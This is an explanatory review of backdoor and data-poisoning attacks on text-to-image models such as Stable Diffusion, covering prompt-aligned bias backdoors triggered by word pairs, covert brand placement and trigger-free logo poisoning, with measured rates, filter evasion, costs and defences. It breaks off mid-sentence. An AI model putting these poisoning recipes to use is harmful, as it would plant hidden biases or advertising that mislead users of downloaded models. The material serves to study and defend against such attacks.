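# Backdoors in Text-to-Image Models That Keep Images Faithful to the Prompt

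## How text-to-image models work and how one can be backdoored

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most backdoor researchers have experimented on Stable Diffusion, which was released to the public in 2022. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it and pass it on, and the next user can't easily tell what was done to it. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model without the user's knowledge, by altering its data, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The trigger is the word, phrase or condition that switches the backdoor on, although some planted behaviours need none. The payload is whatever the backdoor adds to the image or changes in it.

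The first backdoors in image models produced pictures that were obviously wrong. Later ones keep everything the user asked for and change only details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a tie. This is possible because of how these models fill in details that the prompt doesn't specify.

### From a prompt to a picture

Suppose a user types "a man in a suit waiting for a train" into Stable Diffusion. Three neural networks handle the request in turn, following the latent diffusion design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

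The first is the text encoder, which splits the prompt into tokens (words and pieces of words) and converts them into a set of vectors called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

The second network, the denoiser, starts from a grid of random numbers determined by a single integer, the random seed. This grid, called the latent, represents the image in compressed form. At a compression factor of eight per side, an image 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64. At each step the denoiser estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of it. Rombach and colleagues put the usual number of steps for diffusion models at between 25 and 1,000. The text embedding enters through cross-attention, which lets each region of the grid draw on the words relevant to it, so the train takes shape in one place and the suit in another.

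Developers train the denoiser on captioned images. They compress an image into a latent $z$, mix in a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

The network learns whatever regularities link captions to images in its training set, since this objective has no terms specific to ties or trains. It learns a regularity that an attacker has put there in the same way as any other.

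The third network, the decoder, converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Its counterpart, the image encoder, compresses pictures into latents. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the encoder is used only in training.

Current systems keep this layout but use different parts. According to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most leading models now use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as the denoiser and train it by flow matching, which is closely related to the objective above. Text encoders have moved from CLIP, discussed below, to the larger text model T5 and most recently to full language models. The system in *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from a language model with 20 billion parameters and uses a separate language model to first rewrite vague requests into detailed prompts. Each added part is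 another file that the user has to trust. The rewriter is especially relevant to these backdoors because its job is to fill in what the user left out.

### One prompt, many pictures

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, treats the finished picture as a function $x = M(y, \epsilon)$ of the prompt $y$ and the starting noise $\epsilon$. With the same prompt and the same seed, which sets the noise, the model returns the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Since the seed is normally random, a prompt determines a probability distribution over images, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})$, and each run draws one sample from it.

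The prompt fixes some features of that distribution. Nearly every image drawn from a good model will contain a man, a suit and some sign of a railway. The man's age, the weather and the colour of his tie are unspecified attributes, meaning features the prompt does not fix. The model must still give the tie some colour, and how often it comes out red depends on the training data and on chance. An attribute's base rate is how often an untampered model produces it for a given prompt.

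If someone raised the share of red ties from 10 percent to 60 percent, a single red tie would still look ordinary, because some ties were red before. The difference would show only in a batch of pictures.

### CLIP and the CLIP score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model built at OpenAI. The early Stable Diffusion models use CLIP's text half as their text encoder, and researchers usually use the whole model to check whether an image fits a description.

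CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the web. A batch of $N$ matching pairs gives $N^2$ combinations of image and caption. Training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the $N$ true pairs and lowered it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. After training, the vector for a photograph of a dog lies near the vector for "a photo of a dog" and far from the vector for "a cargo ship".

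Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a measure of caption quality. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$,

$$\text{CLIP score} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 stretches the raw similarities, which ran from about zero to about 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. A raw similarity of 0.3 is high, since the scale in practice ends near 0.4, and the LAION-400M collection of web images used 0.3 as the cut-off for keeping an image and its caption. Backdoor studies often report the raw similarity as a percentage, so a good match scores in the twenties.

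The score works well for literal description. It matched human ratings of captions more closely than older measures did, even though those measures had human-written captions for comparison. When Hessel and colleagues compared a true caption with a copy that had one noun swapped for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87 percent of the time. The score did less well on news captions, which require knowledge of the context.

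The score's important limitation for backdoors is that it compares an image with a text. An image of a man in a red tie and an image of a man in a blue tie should match "a man in a suit waiting for a train" about equally well, because the text doesn't mention a tie.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Training a text-to-image model from scratch takes computing power that few organisations have. Most people who want a model for a particular style or product therefore start from a published one and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and produces a new file as large as the original.

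An adapter achieves much the same with a small add-on file. The best-known type comes from *LoRA* (2021), which proposed it for language models, and users of image models have since adopted it. LoRA freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, and the model then runs with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 × 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 × 4 matrix $B$ and a 4 × 1,000 matrix $A$ hold 8,000 in total. On the language model GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

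These savings let a hobbyist produce a good model for watercolour landscapes at home. They help an attacker too, because an adapter that improves watercolours can also contain a second change that its description doesn't mention.

### What an attacker changes and what researchers measure

An attacker wants a backdoored model to produce the payload when the trigger is present and to pass for a clean model otherwise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) calls the first goal specificity and the second utility. Utility means that, without the trigger, the tampered model $\hat{M}$ gives much the same images as the clean model $M$, or $\hat{M}(y, \epsilon) \approx M(y, \epsilon)$.

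Researchers usually measure a backdoor's success as the share of triggered images in which a classifier, or a language model that accepts images, detects the payload. They measure normal behaviour with the CLIP score on trigger-free prompts and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; a lower FID is better. Lin and colleagues added a preservation rate, which is the share of the prompt's other content that still appears in the image when the backdoor fires. They estimated it by having OpenAI's GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each image.

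An attacker can tamper with a model's training data, its weights, or the code that trains or runs it. To tamper with the data, the attacker slips doctored images and captions into a training set, and the victim then trains the model on them. Outsiders can seldom check for such material because, as Zeng and colleagues note, many leading models with public weights are released without any description of their training data. To tamper with the weights, the attacker changes a finished model and republishes it. One method in Lin and colleagues' benchmark edits the weights directly in about 17 seconds, without any training data. A check for one kind of tampering can miss another. Inspecting a dataset doesn't protect a user who downloads doctored weights, and a file can be identical to the publisher's original and still contain a backdoor if the publisher trained on poisoned data.

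Attacks also differ in the component they target. *PEPPER* (2025), a defence paper, divides them into attacks on the text encoder and attacks on the denoiser. The early work includes both kinds.

### Three early attacks

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) tampered only with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Their typical trigger was a single character that looks like a Latin letter but has a different computer code, such as the Cyrillic "o". In one variant, the trigger made the encoder discard the prompt and output the embedding of a hidden instruction, so that a request for boats on a lake produced a picture of the singer Rick Astley. The other variant kept the prompt and added an attribute, for instance turning the picture black and white. Planting one backdoor took under two minutes, and an encoder with 32 of them still classified ordinary images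 almost as accurately as before. A filter for foreign characters would catch the look-alike letters, but Struppek and colleagues point out that emojis, acronyms and whole words also work as triggers.

Their finding that clean prompts are unaffected does not always hold for prompts close in meaning to the payload. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, re-created the attack and tested such prompts without the trigger. With a black-and-white backdoor in place, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour image. This backdoor shifted the embeddings of nearby prompts over nine times as far as those of matched control prompts, though for a backdoor aimed at dogs the ratio was only 1.5. Averages over a broad set of prompts hide this damage because so few of the prompts fall near the payload. An inspector who guessed the payload would know which prompts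 to test, but guessing it would be hard.

BadDiffusion, an attack by Chou and colleagues, targets image generators that take no text and puts the trigger in the starting noise. In their main example, a generator of faces worked normally on ordinary noise but produced one fixed picture of a cat when the noise contained a pattern shaped like a pair of glasses. They altered the training procedure as well as the training images, which makes this the closest of the early attacks to tampering with code. Image quality without the trigger stayed about the same and in some runs improved, so a buyer who checked only quality would have accepted the model. They also found a simple defence by accident when clipping values to the normal pixel range at every denoising step disabled the backdoor. They did not expect this defence to work against an attacker who had planned for it.

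Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, moved the attack into the denoiser of Stable Diffusion. Their framework, BadT2I, had three kinds of payload: stamping a small picture in the corner (best success rate 98.8 percent), replacing one object with another, such as a dog with a cat (73 percent), and changing the style (75.7 percent). FID on clean prompts rose from 12.97 to at most 13.44, a negligible change. The backdoor remained after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on normal images with the trigger added to their captions did remove it, but only someone who already knows the trigger can do this.

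Such success rates depend on how the images are judged. Zhai and colleagues measured 65.8 percent for the change from dog to cat, using a classifier they had trained for the purpose. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on a slightly later Stable Diffusion and measured 40.3 percent with GPT-4o and 24.8 percent with a standard image classifier. For the black-and-white style, their rate was higher than the original, at 91.3 percent compared with 75.7 percent.

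### When the picture gives the backdoor away

Many of these payloads are easy to notice. A user who asks for boats and gets Rick Astley knows that something is wrong, as does one who asks for a dog and gets a cat. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the prompt's other content survived such attacks. When the Rickrolling attack replaced the whole prompt, only 5.5 percent survived. The three BadT2I payloads preserved between 82 and 91 percent, but a strange stamp in the corner is still conspicuous, and so is a cat in place of the main subject the user requested. Automatic checks can also look for a mismatch with the prompt, since a picture that has lost the prompt's content should have a lower CLIP score.

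Only someone who compares the picture with the prompt can notice the clue. There is also no clue when the payload does not contradict the prompt, as when a black-and-white picture is generated for "a boat" rather than "a red boat". The attribute variant of Rickrolling could already add payloads of this kind in 2022, though with a trigger that ordinary users would hardly ever type by accident.

Let $R(y)$ be the set of all images that satisfy prompt $y$. A backdoor that produces a cat when the prompt is for a dog generates an image outside $R(y)$. A prompt-aligned backdoor keeps its images inside $R(y)$, so they still show everything described in the prompt, but it makes an unspecified attribute $a$ more frequent. The attribute's rate in the tampered model, $\hat{p}(a \mid y)$, is well above its base rate in the clean model, $p(a \mid y)$. The clean model could still have produced each individual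 image.

Attackers of this kind can also use everyday words as triggers, because the resulting images look normal. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes models in which the word "coffee" pulled images towards Starbucks and "burger" towards McDonald's, and a cruder version that needed no trigger. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) made the approach systematic by using pairs of common words. They assume the attack will go unnoticed because users who see everything they mentioned in the prompt tend to overlook the rest of the picture.

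## Hiding a bias in what the prompt leaves unsaid

Naseh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tampered with a copy of Stable Diffusion XL so that prompts containing both "president" and "writing", two ordinary words, would tend to produce a bald man in a red tie. They chose the bald head and the tie as a stand-in for political propaganda. For prompts about a president writing something, about one in eight of the standard model's pictures show a bald man in a red tie, compared with nearly two in three of the tampered copy's. The tampered copy's pictures matched their prompts as well as the standard model's did.

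The study has three versions, and some headline figures differ between them. The June 2024 version, *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), reported more than a million generated images. The USENIX Security conference version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), reported over 200,000. The bias rates below come from the October 2024 preprint and match the June rates wherever both versions report the same test.

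### Captions with words missing

A training picture might show a bald president in a red tie writing a letter. A full caption would mention the baldness and the tie. During training, the denoiser learns to rely on any caption word that helps it predict what the picture contains. With a full caption, it would link the tie to the words "red tie". It can already draw a red tie from those words, so it would learn very little.

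The attacker deletes the words describing the tie from the captions and leaves the images unchanged. Because every image still shows the tie, predicting it still lowers the training loss, but the network must now infer it from the remaining text. The captions vary in setting and phrasing but all share the words "president" and "writing", so the network comes to associate the tie with that pair. The captions are accurate but incomplete, as web captions usually are.

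With nothing else in the training set, the network could take a shortcut and put red ties on all presidents, whether or not they are writing. Naseh and colleagues therefore added clean pictures whose captions contain just one of the two words, such as presidents doing other things and other people writing. On these pictures, predicting a red tie makes the training error larger. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two words, and $p$ and $\hat{p}$ again for the rates of attribute $a$ in the clean and the tampered model, the attacker wants

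$$\hat{p}(a \mid w_1, w_2) \gg p(a \mid w_1, w_2), \qquad \hat{p}(a \mid w_1 \text{ only}) \approx p(a \mid w_1 \text{ only}), \qquad \hat{p}(a \mid w_2 \text{ only}) \approx p(a \mid w_2 \text{ only})$$

Adding more clean training pictures made the attribute appear less often for prompts with only one trigger word. Raising the number of poisoned pictures from 50 to 1,600 made the attribute more common for both kinds of prompt, though more slowly for those with one trigger word. An attacker who wants a stronger effect must therefore accept more leakage or supply more clean pictures.

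They planted six attributes, each tied to a noun and a verb or adjective. The six were the bald president, a president in front of a yellow wall, Einstein in a top hat, an old Chinese person eating, a dark-skinned doctor reading and a female professor in a "cinematic" picture. They also showed examples with a more obvious commercial or emotional purpose, including a boy in a Nike T-shirt and a sad student. Female professors and dark-skinned doctors were rare in the clean models' pictures. The same technique could make images of such professions more representative, as Naseh and colleagues point out, but it would still be a backdoor if users didn't know about it.

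The attacker has to get pictures into the training set and know what type of model will be trained on them, but needs no access to the training process. The attacker could be a dishonest employee who adds the pictures to a company's dataset, or the company itself, acting as a matter of policy. It could also be someone who fine-tunes a public model on the pictures and uploads the result to a sharing site, or an outsider who posts them online and hopes that a developer's web crawler collects them. Of these attackers, the outsider has the least control and is the most affected by filters on training data.

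### Why the training pairs pass a CLIP filter

Developers who collect captioned images from the web usually discard pairs in which the text and the picture don't match. This filter helps against cruder poisoning. For example, if an attacker labels pictures of cats as dogs so that "dog" will produce cats, those pairs will have low CLIP similarity and the filter will remove many of them.

By contrast, a picture of a bald president in a red tie writing a letter matches a caption about a president writing a letter. The caption doesn't mention ties or hair, so the picture can't contradict it on either. The tie may move the picture's vector slightly, but so do the desk, the window and everything else the caption leaves out. Real photographs are full of such details, so a filter strict enough to reject them would reject most clean pairs too.

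Naseh and colleagues also ran the filter before using the pictures. They computed the CLIP similarity of each pair and discarded those below LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3. Before this selection, the pairs had an average similarity of 0.33 with a spread of 0.03, and about 78 percent passed. The attacker therefore loses roughly one picture in five to the filter and can replace each one for a few cents.

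The paper's main text places this check after the deletion of the telltale words, but its pseudocode places it before. A developer would see only the shortened captions, so if the pseudocode is right, the 78 percent may not hold exactly for the pairs that reach a real filter. The difference is probably small, because the shortened caption still describes the picture correctly.

### What they measured

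The bias rate is the share of generated images that show the attacker's chosen attribute. For each word pair, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 400 poisoned pictures, wrote 300 test prompts of varying length that contained both words, and generated 20 images per prompt from different random seeds. That gives 6,000 images for the tampered model and another 6,000 for the clean one. With $y_i$ for the prompts and $\epsilon_{ij}$ for the starting noise,

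$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{1}{6000} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \sum_{j=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[a \text{ appears in } M(y_i, \epsilon_{ij})\right]$$

The same formula applied to the clean model gives the base rate. To avoid checking so many images by hand, the evaluation used LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to answer a yes-or-no question about each one.

| Words in the prompt | Attribute | Model | Bias rate, clean | Bias rate, tampered | CLIP score, clean | CLIP score, tampered |
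|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Chinese, eating | old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| professor, cinematic | female | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| president, writing | yellow wall | SD 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | SD 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | SD 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 19.9 | 19.9 |

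The tampered models' CLIP scores differ from the clean models' by at most 0.1. Both are well below the training pairs' average of 33 on the same scale, so the low scores don't reveal the tampering. Someone who received a tampered model and checked only how well its images match their prompts would find nothing wrong.

The tampered models also behaved almost normally on prompts that contained neither word. The share of dark-skinned people, for instance, went from 7.3 to 7.7 percent. The biggest change was in the share of old people, which rose from 12.2 to 14.1 percent.

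The preprint's abstract reports that the biases increase four to eight times. That is about right for five of the six rows, but the share of old people in pictures of Chinese people eating increased by a factor of only 1.6. Untampered SDXL already drew an old person 44 percent of the time, which left less room for an increase. A high base rate can also help hide the attack, because an inspector who noticed many old faces could reasonably attribute them to the original training data, and would be partly right. Only a comparison with the clean model would show that 44 points were there before and that the attacker added 25.

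People checked LLaVA's answers for 500 of the pictures and agreed with it about skin colour in 97.6 percent of them. For the top hat, they disagreed with it on almost one picture in ten, but the disagreements cancelled out, so both gave the same overall rate of 73.4 percent. The comparison covers only these two attributes, and whether a person looks old is a vaguer question than either.

A more serious limitation is that the language model GPT-4 wrote all the test prompts as well as the prompts used to generate the poisoned pictures. The test prompts may therefore resemble the training captions more closely than real users' prompts would, in which case the rates in the table are somewhat too high. The researchers used GPT-4 for the test prompts because they searched two large collections of real prompts and found too few containing both words.

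### Why the attacker doesn't want 100 percent

Unlike in most backdoor research, a higher success rate can make this attack worse, because users are more likely to notice the bias. If every president shown writing is bald and wears a red tie, a user who generates a handful of pictures will start to get suspicious. At a rate of 65 percent, a set of four pictures would include at least one without the attribute about five times out of six, assuming the pictures are independent draws. Naseh and colleagues therefore aim for a rate clearly above the clean model's but not high enough to attract attention.

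Their own results show that this is difficult to arrange for every user. In a separate test, they took one short prompt per attribute and generated 1,000 pictures from each. The bias rate was 88.6 percent for the bald president, 99.4 percent for the female professor, 100 percent for both the dark-skinned doctor and the old Chinese person, and 74.3 percent for Einstein in a top hat. The rates in the table are lower because they are averages over prompts of very different lengths, some over 30 tokens, and the other text in a long prompt weakens the effect of the two trigger words.

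A user who repeatedly generates images from a short prompt will therefore see the same attribute almost every time, while one who writes elaborate prompts may never notice a pattern. The preprint's claim that the bias is hard to notice is based on the CLIP scores and the moderate average rate, not on tests with viewers. The near-100 percent rates for short prompts are evidence against this claim, at least for attributes as visible as a top hat.

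### Leakage from single words

The clean pictures were supposed to keep the backdoor quiet when only one of the words appears. They did so to very different degrees.

| Word alone in the prompt | Attribute | Bias rate, clean | Bias rate, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor | female | 14.7% | 59.7% |
| cinematic | female | 15.8% | 37.9% |
| doctor | dark skin | 16.6% | 33.9% |
| reading | dark skin | 9.8% | 31.1% |
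| Chinese | old person | 32.1% | 42.6% |
| president | bald, red tie | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| Einstein | top hat | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| president | yellow wall | 19.4% | 20.4% |

The backdoor worked almost as often with "professor" alone as with both trigger words, at rates of 59.7 percent and 68.5 percent. The yellow wall, by contrast, barely leaked. Naseh and colleagues call the professor result a limitation and do not establish which kinds of word leak most.

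The pair of trigger words is the attacker's main protection against a search. Naseh and colleagues calculated in the June 2024 version that 1,000 common words give a million combinations, or about half that if word order makes no difference. An inspector would have to test each combination with several prompts and many pictures. They concluded that such a search is not feasible, especially through a paid service with a daily limit. But where single words leak as strongly as "professor" did, an inspector could test the 1,000 words one at a time and have a good chance of finding the problem. This shortcut does not work for a backdoor like the yellow wall.

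### How often the trigger would fire

The word pairs used as triggers in the experiments were uncommon in real prompts, although the conference version describes triggers made of common word sequences that ordinary users activate unintentionally. For the June 2024 version, Naseh and colleagues counted the pairs in about 7 million prompts that people had typed into Midjourney, a commercial image generator. "Chinese" and "eating" appeared together eight times, "doctor" and "reading" three times, "president" and "writing" twice, and "professor" and "cinematic" not at all.

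These counts look too low. The style word "cinematic" appears in 14 percent of all prompts, and 2,399 prompts contain "professor". If the two words were independent, about 335 prompts would contain both, so a true count of zero is hard to believe. "Chinese" and "eating" should likewise appear together about 210 times by chance. Perhaps the counting method missed some matches. Even at the rates expected by chance, though, each pair would appear in fewer than one prompt in 20,000.

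A pair that almost nobody types is very hard for an inspector to find, but it also reaches almost no users. To influence many people, an attacker would have to choose a more common pair, and an inspector could start the search with the most common ones. In the professor case, the leakage would have had far more effect than the backdoor itself. At the rates in the table above, with one picture for each of the 2,399 prompts that mention a professor, the tampered model would draw roughly 1,080 more women than the clean one. The planned trigger would have added a few hundred at most, and none if the count of zero is correct.

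### Retraining and clustering

Naseh and colleagues tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning two of the tampered models, those for the doctor and for Einstein, on 5,000 to 50,000 clean samples. The bias rate fell further with more samples, but even with 50,000 it stayed above the clean model's rate. A hobbyist who adapts a downloaded model to a new style will typically use far fewer images, so the bias would probably survive in the adapted version and affect the next person who uses it.

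They also tested mixing the poisoned pictures into a larger clean dataset from the start. The number of poisoned pictures stayed at 400 while the dataset grew from 10,000 to 200,000. At the largest size, the poisoned share was 0.2 percent, and the bias rate was still well above the clean model's. This suggests the attack could work when a company updates an existing model with newly collected images. It doesn't show that 400 pictures on the open web could affect a model trained from scratch. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, they would be one pair in a million, and the researchers note that training at that scale was beyond an academic budget.

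They admitted that detection was too hard in the realistic case, where the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attribute. They instead assumed that the defender already suspects a particular pair of words and wants to confirm the suspicion. For the doctor and for Einstein, they wrote 100 prompts with both words and 100 with only the noun, ran them through the tampered and clean models, and collected the final latents. They then sorted the latents into two groups by similarity using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

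In the tampered model, prompts with both words tended to fall into the same cluster. For the doctor, 70.2 percent were in one cluster and 28.1 percent in the other, compared with 58.7 and 42.6 percent in the clean model. For Einstein, the split was 53.8 to 16.9 percent in the tampered model and close to even in the clean one. The figures are hard to interpret beyond that because the two shares don't add up to 100 percent, as they should. For Einstein, they add up to about 71 percent in the tampered model and 77 percent in the clean one.

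Even with clean arithmetic, the test would be of limited use because it requires the trigger words, and a defender who has those can generate a hundred pictures with each model and look at them. The clustering's one advantage over looking is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the right detail. Removal methods that erase a chosen concept from a model instead require the defender to know the attribute. An ordinary user of a downloaded model knows neither the trigger words nor the attribute.

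### What it costs

The conference version puts the cost of the attack at $10 to $15, while the preprint's abstract gives $12 to $18, apparently because the totals include different things. According to the preprint's breakdown, getting the 400 pictures that passed the CLIP filter took about 500 Midjourney requests at two to three cents each, or $10 to $15. Having GPT-4 write the prompts added $2.80. Reusing prompts for several pictures would reduce the total to about $6. None of these totals includes the computing time for fine-tuning, but an attacker who only posts the pictures online doesn't pay for that, since the victim does the training.

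Before good image generators existed, an attacker would have struggled to get suitable pictures. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for some they could have used. They found 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing", but only one of the pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. They found 88 captions for the Einstein example, but none of the pictures showed a top hat. The attribute with the most usable pictures, old Chinese people eating, had 58. An attacker in 2020 would have had to stage or edit hundreds of photographs. Now an attacker can use a commercial generator to make pictures with any attribute they can describe, and these are good enough to pass as ordinary training data.

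The attack also requires less skill now, because the researchers' software has been public since June 2025 in an archive called *Backdooring Bias ((B^2)) into Diffusion Models* (2025). The software helps people who want to build defences, but attackers can use it too.

### Later tests

Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022 and SDXL from 2023, so both were already ageing when the conference version appeared. In the main follow-up, *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) again used Stable Diffusion 2, rebuilding the attack with 17 different attributes, including cowboy hats, sleeve tattoos and Nike T-shirts. They used FLUX, a newer generator, only to make the poisoned pictures.

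The attack also worked for Cai and colleagues, and more strongly. The average bias rate was 86 to 90 percent, depending on which of three image-reading models judged the pictures. The Nike T-shirt appeared in 85 to 89 percent of the pictures, which gives a measured rate for the commercial use that Naseh's group had only illustrated. Red glasses were the weakest payload, at 42 to 47 percent. Cai and colleagues compared the tampered models with repaired ones but did not include the clean model's base rates in the comparison. That hardly matters for sleeve tattoos, which few doctors or presidents have in any model's pictures. But for gender, race and age, part of the 85 to 100 percent may predate the attack.

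They also tried to repair the models with several existing methods. After one that edits concepts directly in the weights, two of the judges still found the planted race in 95 and 97 percent of the pictures, while the third found it in 1.7 percent, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong. A bias rate from a single automatic judge is therefore weak evidence when people themselves find the attribute hard to define.

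Detection has made some progress since the clustering test. In *OpenBias*, an earlier detector, a language model reads the prompts and proposes possible biases, and a second model looks for them in the generated pictures. Cai and colleagues report that Naseh and colleagues had tried it against their backdoors and found it unreliable. This is unsurprising, because a language model given a prompt about Einstein writing is unlikely to propose a top hat as a possible bias. *AutoDebias* instead starts from the pictures and looks for unrequested details that recur. It identified the planted attribute with an average accuracy of 91.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for OpenBias, though the OpenBias average covers only the two of five attribute groups on which it could be scored.

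The test was easier than real detection would be, though, because Cai and colleagues began with prompts that already contained the trigger, and people had removed the ambiguous pictures beforehand. With their method, a defender doesn't have to guess the attribute but still has to guess the trigger words. Their repair step reduced the average bias rate to between 12 and 20 percent, which they call negligible in the abstract. Even 12 percent, about one picture in eight, is high for an attribute with a base rate near zero.

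*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies biases that can't be spotted by looking for a fixed visual feature, such as a hat.

These experiments don't show how well the word-pair attack would work in a current system, where a language model often rewrites the user's request before it reaches the image model. If the rewritten prompt specifies that the president has grey hair and a blue tie, the backdoor would have to contradict the text to have any effect. The attack might then fail, or it might show up as a lower CLIP score. An attacker could instead tamper with the rewriter so that it explicitly adds the red tie to the prompt. The image model would then be clean, so testing it alone would not reveal the attack.

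## Logos and moods that appear without a trigger word

Naseh and colleagues used rarely typed word pairs as triggers. An attacker who wants to reach more people can choose a much more common word, or use no trigger word.

### Branding a common word

*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) ties its backdoor to common words. In its scenario, a fast-food company pays the developer of an image generator to promote its brand. When a prompt contains the word "burger", the picture still shows a burger but will probably include the company's branding as well. The developer keeps the details subtle to avoid a backlash.

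The researchers collected about 1,400 pictures of McDonald's burgers, Coca-Cola drinks and Starbucks coffee, and planted backdoors in the image generators Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. They tried tampering with the tokenizer (which splits the prompt into tokens), the text encoder and the image-generating network. The backdoors raised the bias towards the brands to more than five times its usual level. That multiple is hard to interpret without the base rate, since a rise from 1 percent of pictures to 5 percent is also fivefold. The choice of component matters more for anyone inspecting a model, because if the tampering is in the tokenizer, every weight in the model can match the publisher's original.

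Vice and colleagues note that Google had already begun placing advertisements in AI-generated search results. They accept advertising as normal but argue that companies have a duty to be open about it. In their scenario, the branding is a backdoor because the developer conceals the advertising deal.

### Learning a logo that no caption mentions

A backdoor triggered by the word "burger" affects only people who ask for burgers. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used no trigger word and got logos into pictures of almost anything.

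Fine-tuning has a known problem in which a model trained on a dozen photographs of a dog, all taken on the same sofa, may include the sofa in later pictures too. Jang and colleagues tested whether they could produce this effect on purpose. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they then asked for ordinary scenes, such as a campfire, the toy appeared in every picture.

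Unlike the captions in the word-pair attack, the toy captions had no words in common that the network could associate with the toy, so it learned to draw the toy whatever the prompt. Now suppose that a share $r$ of the training pictures contains a logo and that the captions give no hint of which ones. Then for every caption $y$,

$$\Pr(\text{logo} \mid y) = r$$

A model that fitted this training set perfectly would put the logo in a share $r$ of its own pictures.

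For the main experiments, the researchers wrote software that edits a logo into existing pictures where it looks natural, such as on the back of a chair, and leaves the captions unchanged. In one tarot card, the NVIDIA logo became a crown. The researchers used eight invented logos, for which the base rate should be practically zero, and six real ones that SDXL could not already draw.

The researchers doctored two datasets of the kind people share on sites such as Hugging Face. One contained 3,000 varied, high-quality pictures from a public collection of Midjourney images, which a user might download to improve a model in general. The other contained 78 tarot cards, for teaching a model that style. The attacker only has to upload the doctored set and wait for people to train on it.

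### How often the logo appeared

After fine-tuning, Jang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from new prompts that did not contain the word "logo" and counted the logos with an automatic detector. On average across the eight invented logos, the logo appeared in 10.5 percent of the pictures when 25 percent of the Midjourney set was poisoned, 25.6 percent when half was poisoned, and 45.0 percent when the whole set was poisoned. The tarot rates were similar, at 14.3, 21.3 and 39.7 percent.

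All six rates are between 40 and 57 percent of the poisoned share, well below what a perfect fit to the training data would produce. One likely reason is that SDXL had already learned from a vast number of pictures without these logos. The detector also misses some heavily stylised logos, which would make the measured rates too low, but it may have counted some logos that weren't there. When the researchers showed people and GPT-4o the logo and pictures that the detector had flagged, both agreed with the detector about 85 percent of the time.

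The logos hardly affected how well the pictures matched their prompts. The CLIP score was 0.313 for the model trained on poisoned pictures and 0.314 for one trained on the originals. For the tarot cards, a measure of similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

The attack also worked on other generators. When the whole Midjourney set was poisoned, the logo rate was 27.6 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 23.9 percent for FLUX, which uses a transformer. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because their architectures and image sizes differ. They saw the logo blend more clearly and naturally into FLUX's pictures, so better generators may make the attack harder to see.

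The main limitation is the number of pictures the attacker has to doctor. A trigger reduces it a great deal, as the logo rates for the Midjourney set show:

| Share of dataset poisoned | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
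| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Poisoning 5 percent of the set and tying the logo to "backpack" had slightly more effect on backpack pictures than poisoning the whole set had on pictures in general. With a trigger word $w$, the relevant share is no longer $r$ but

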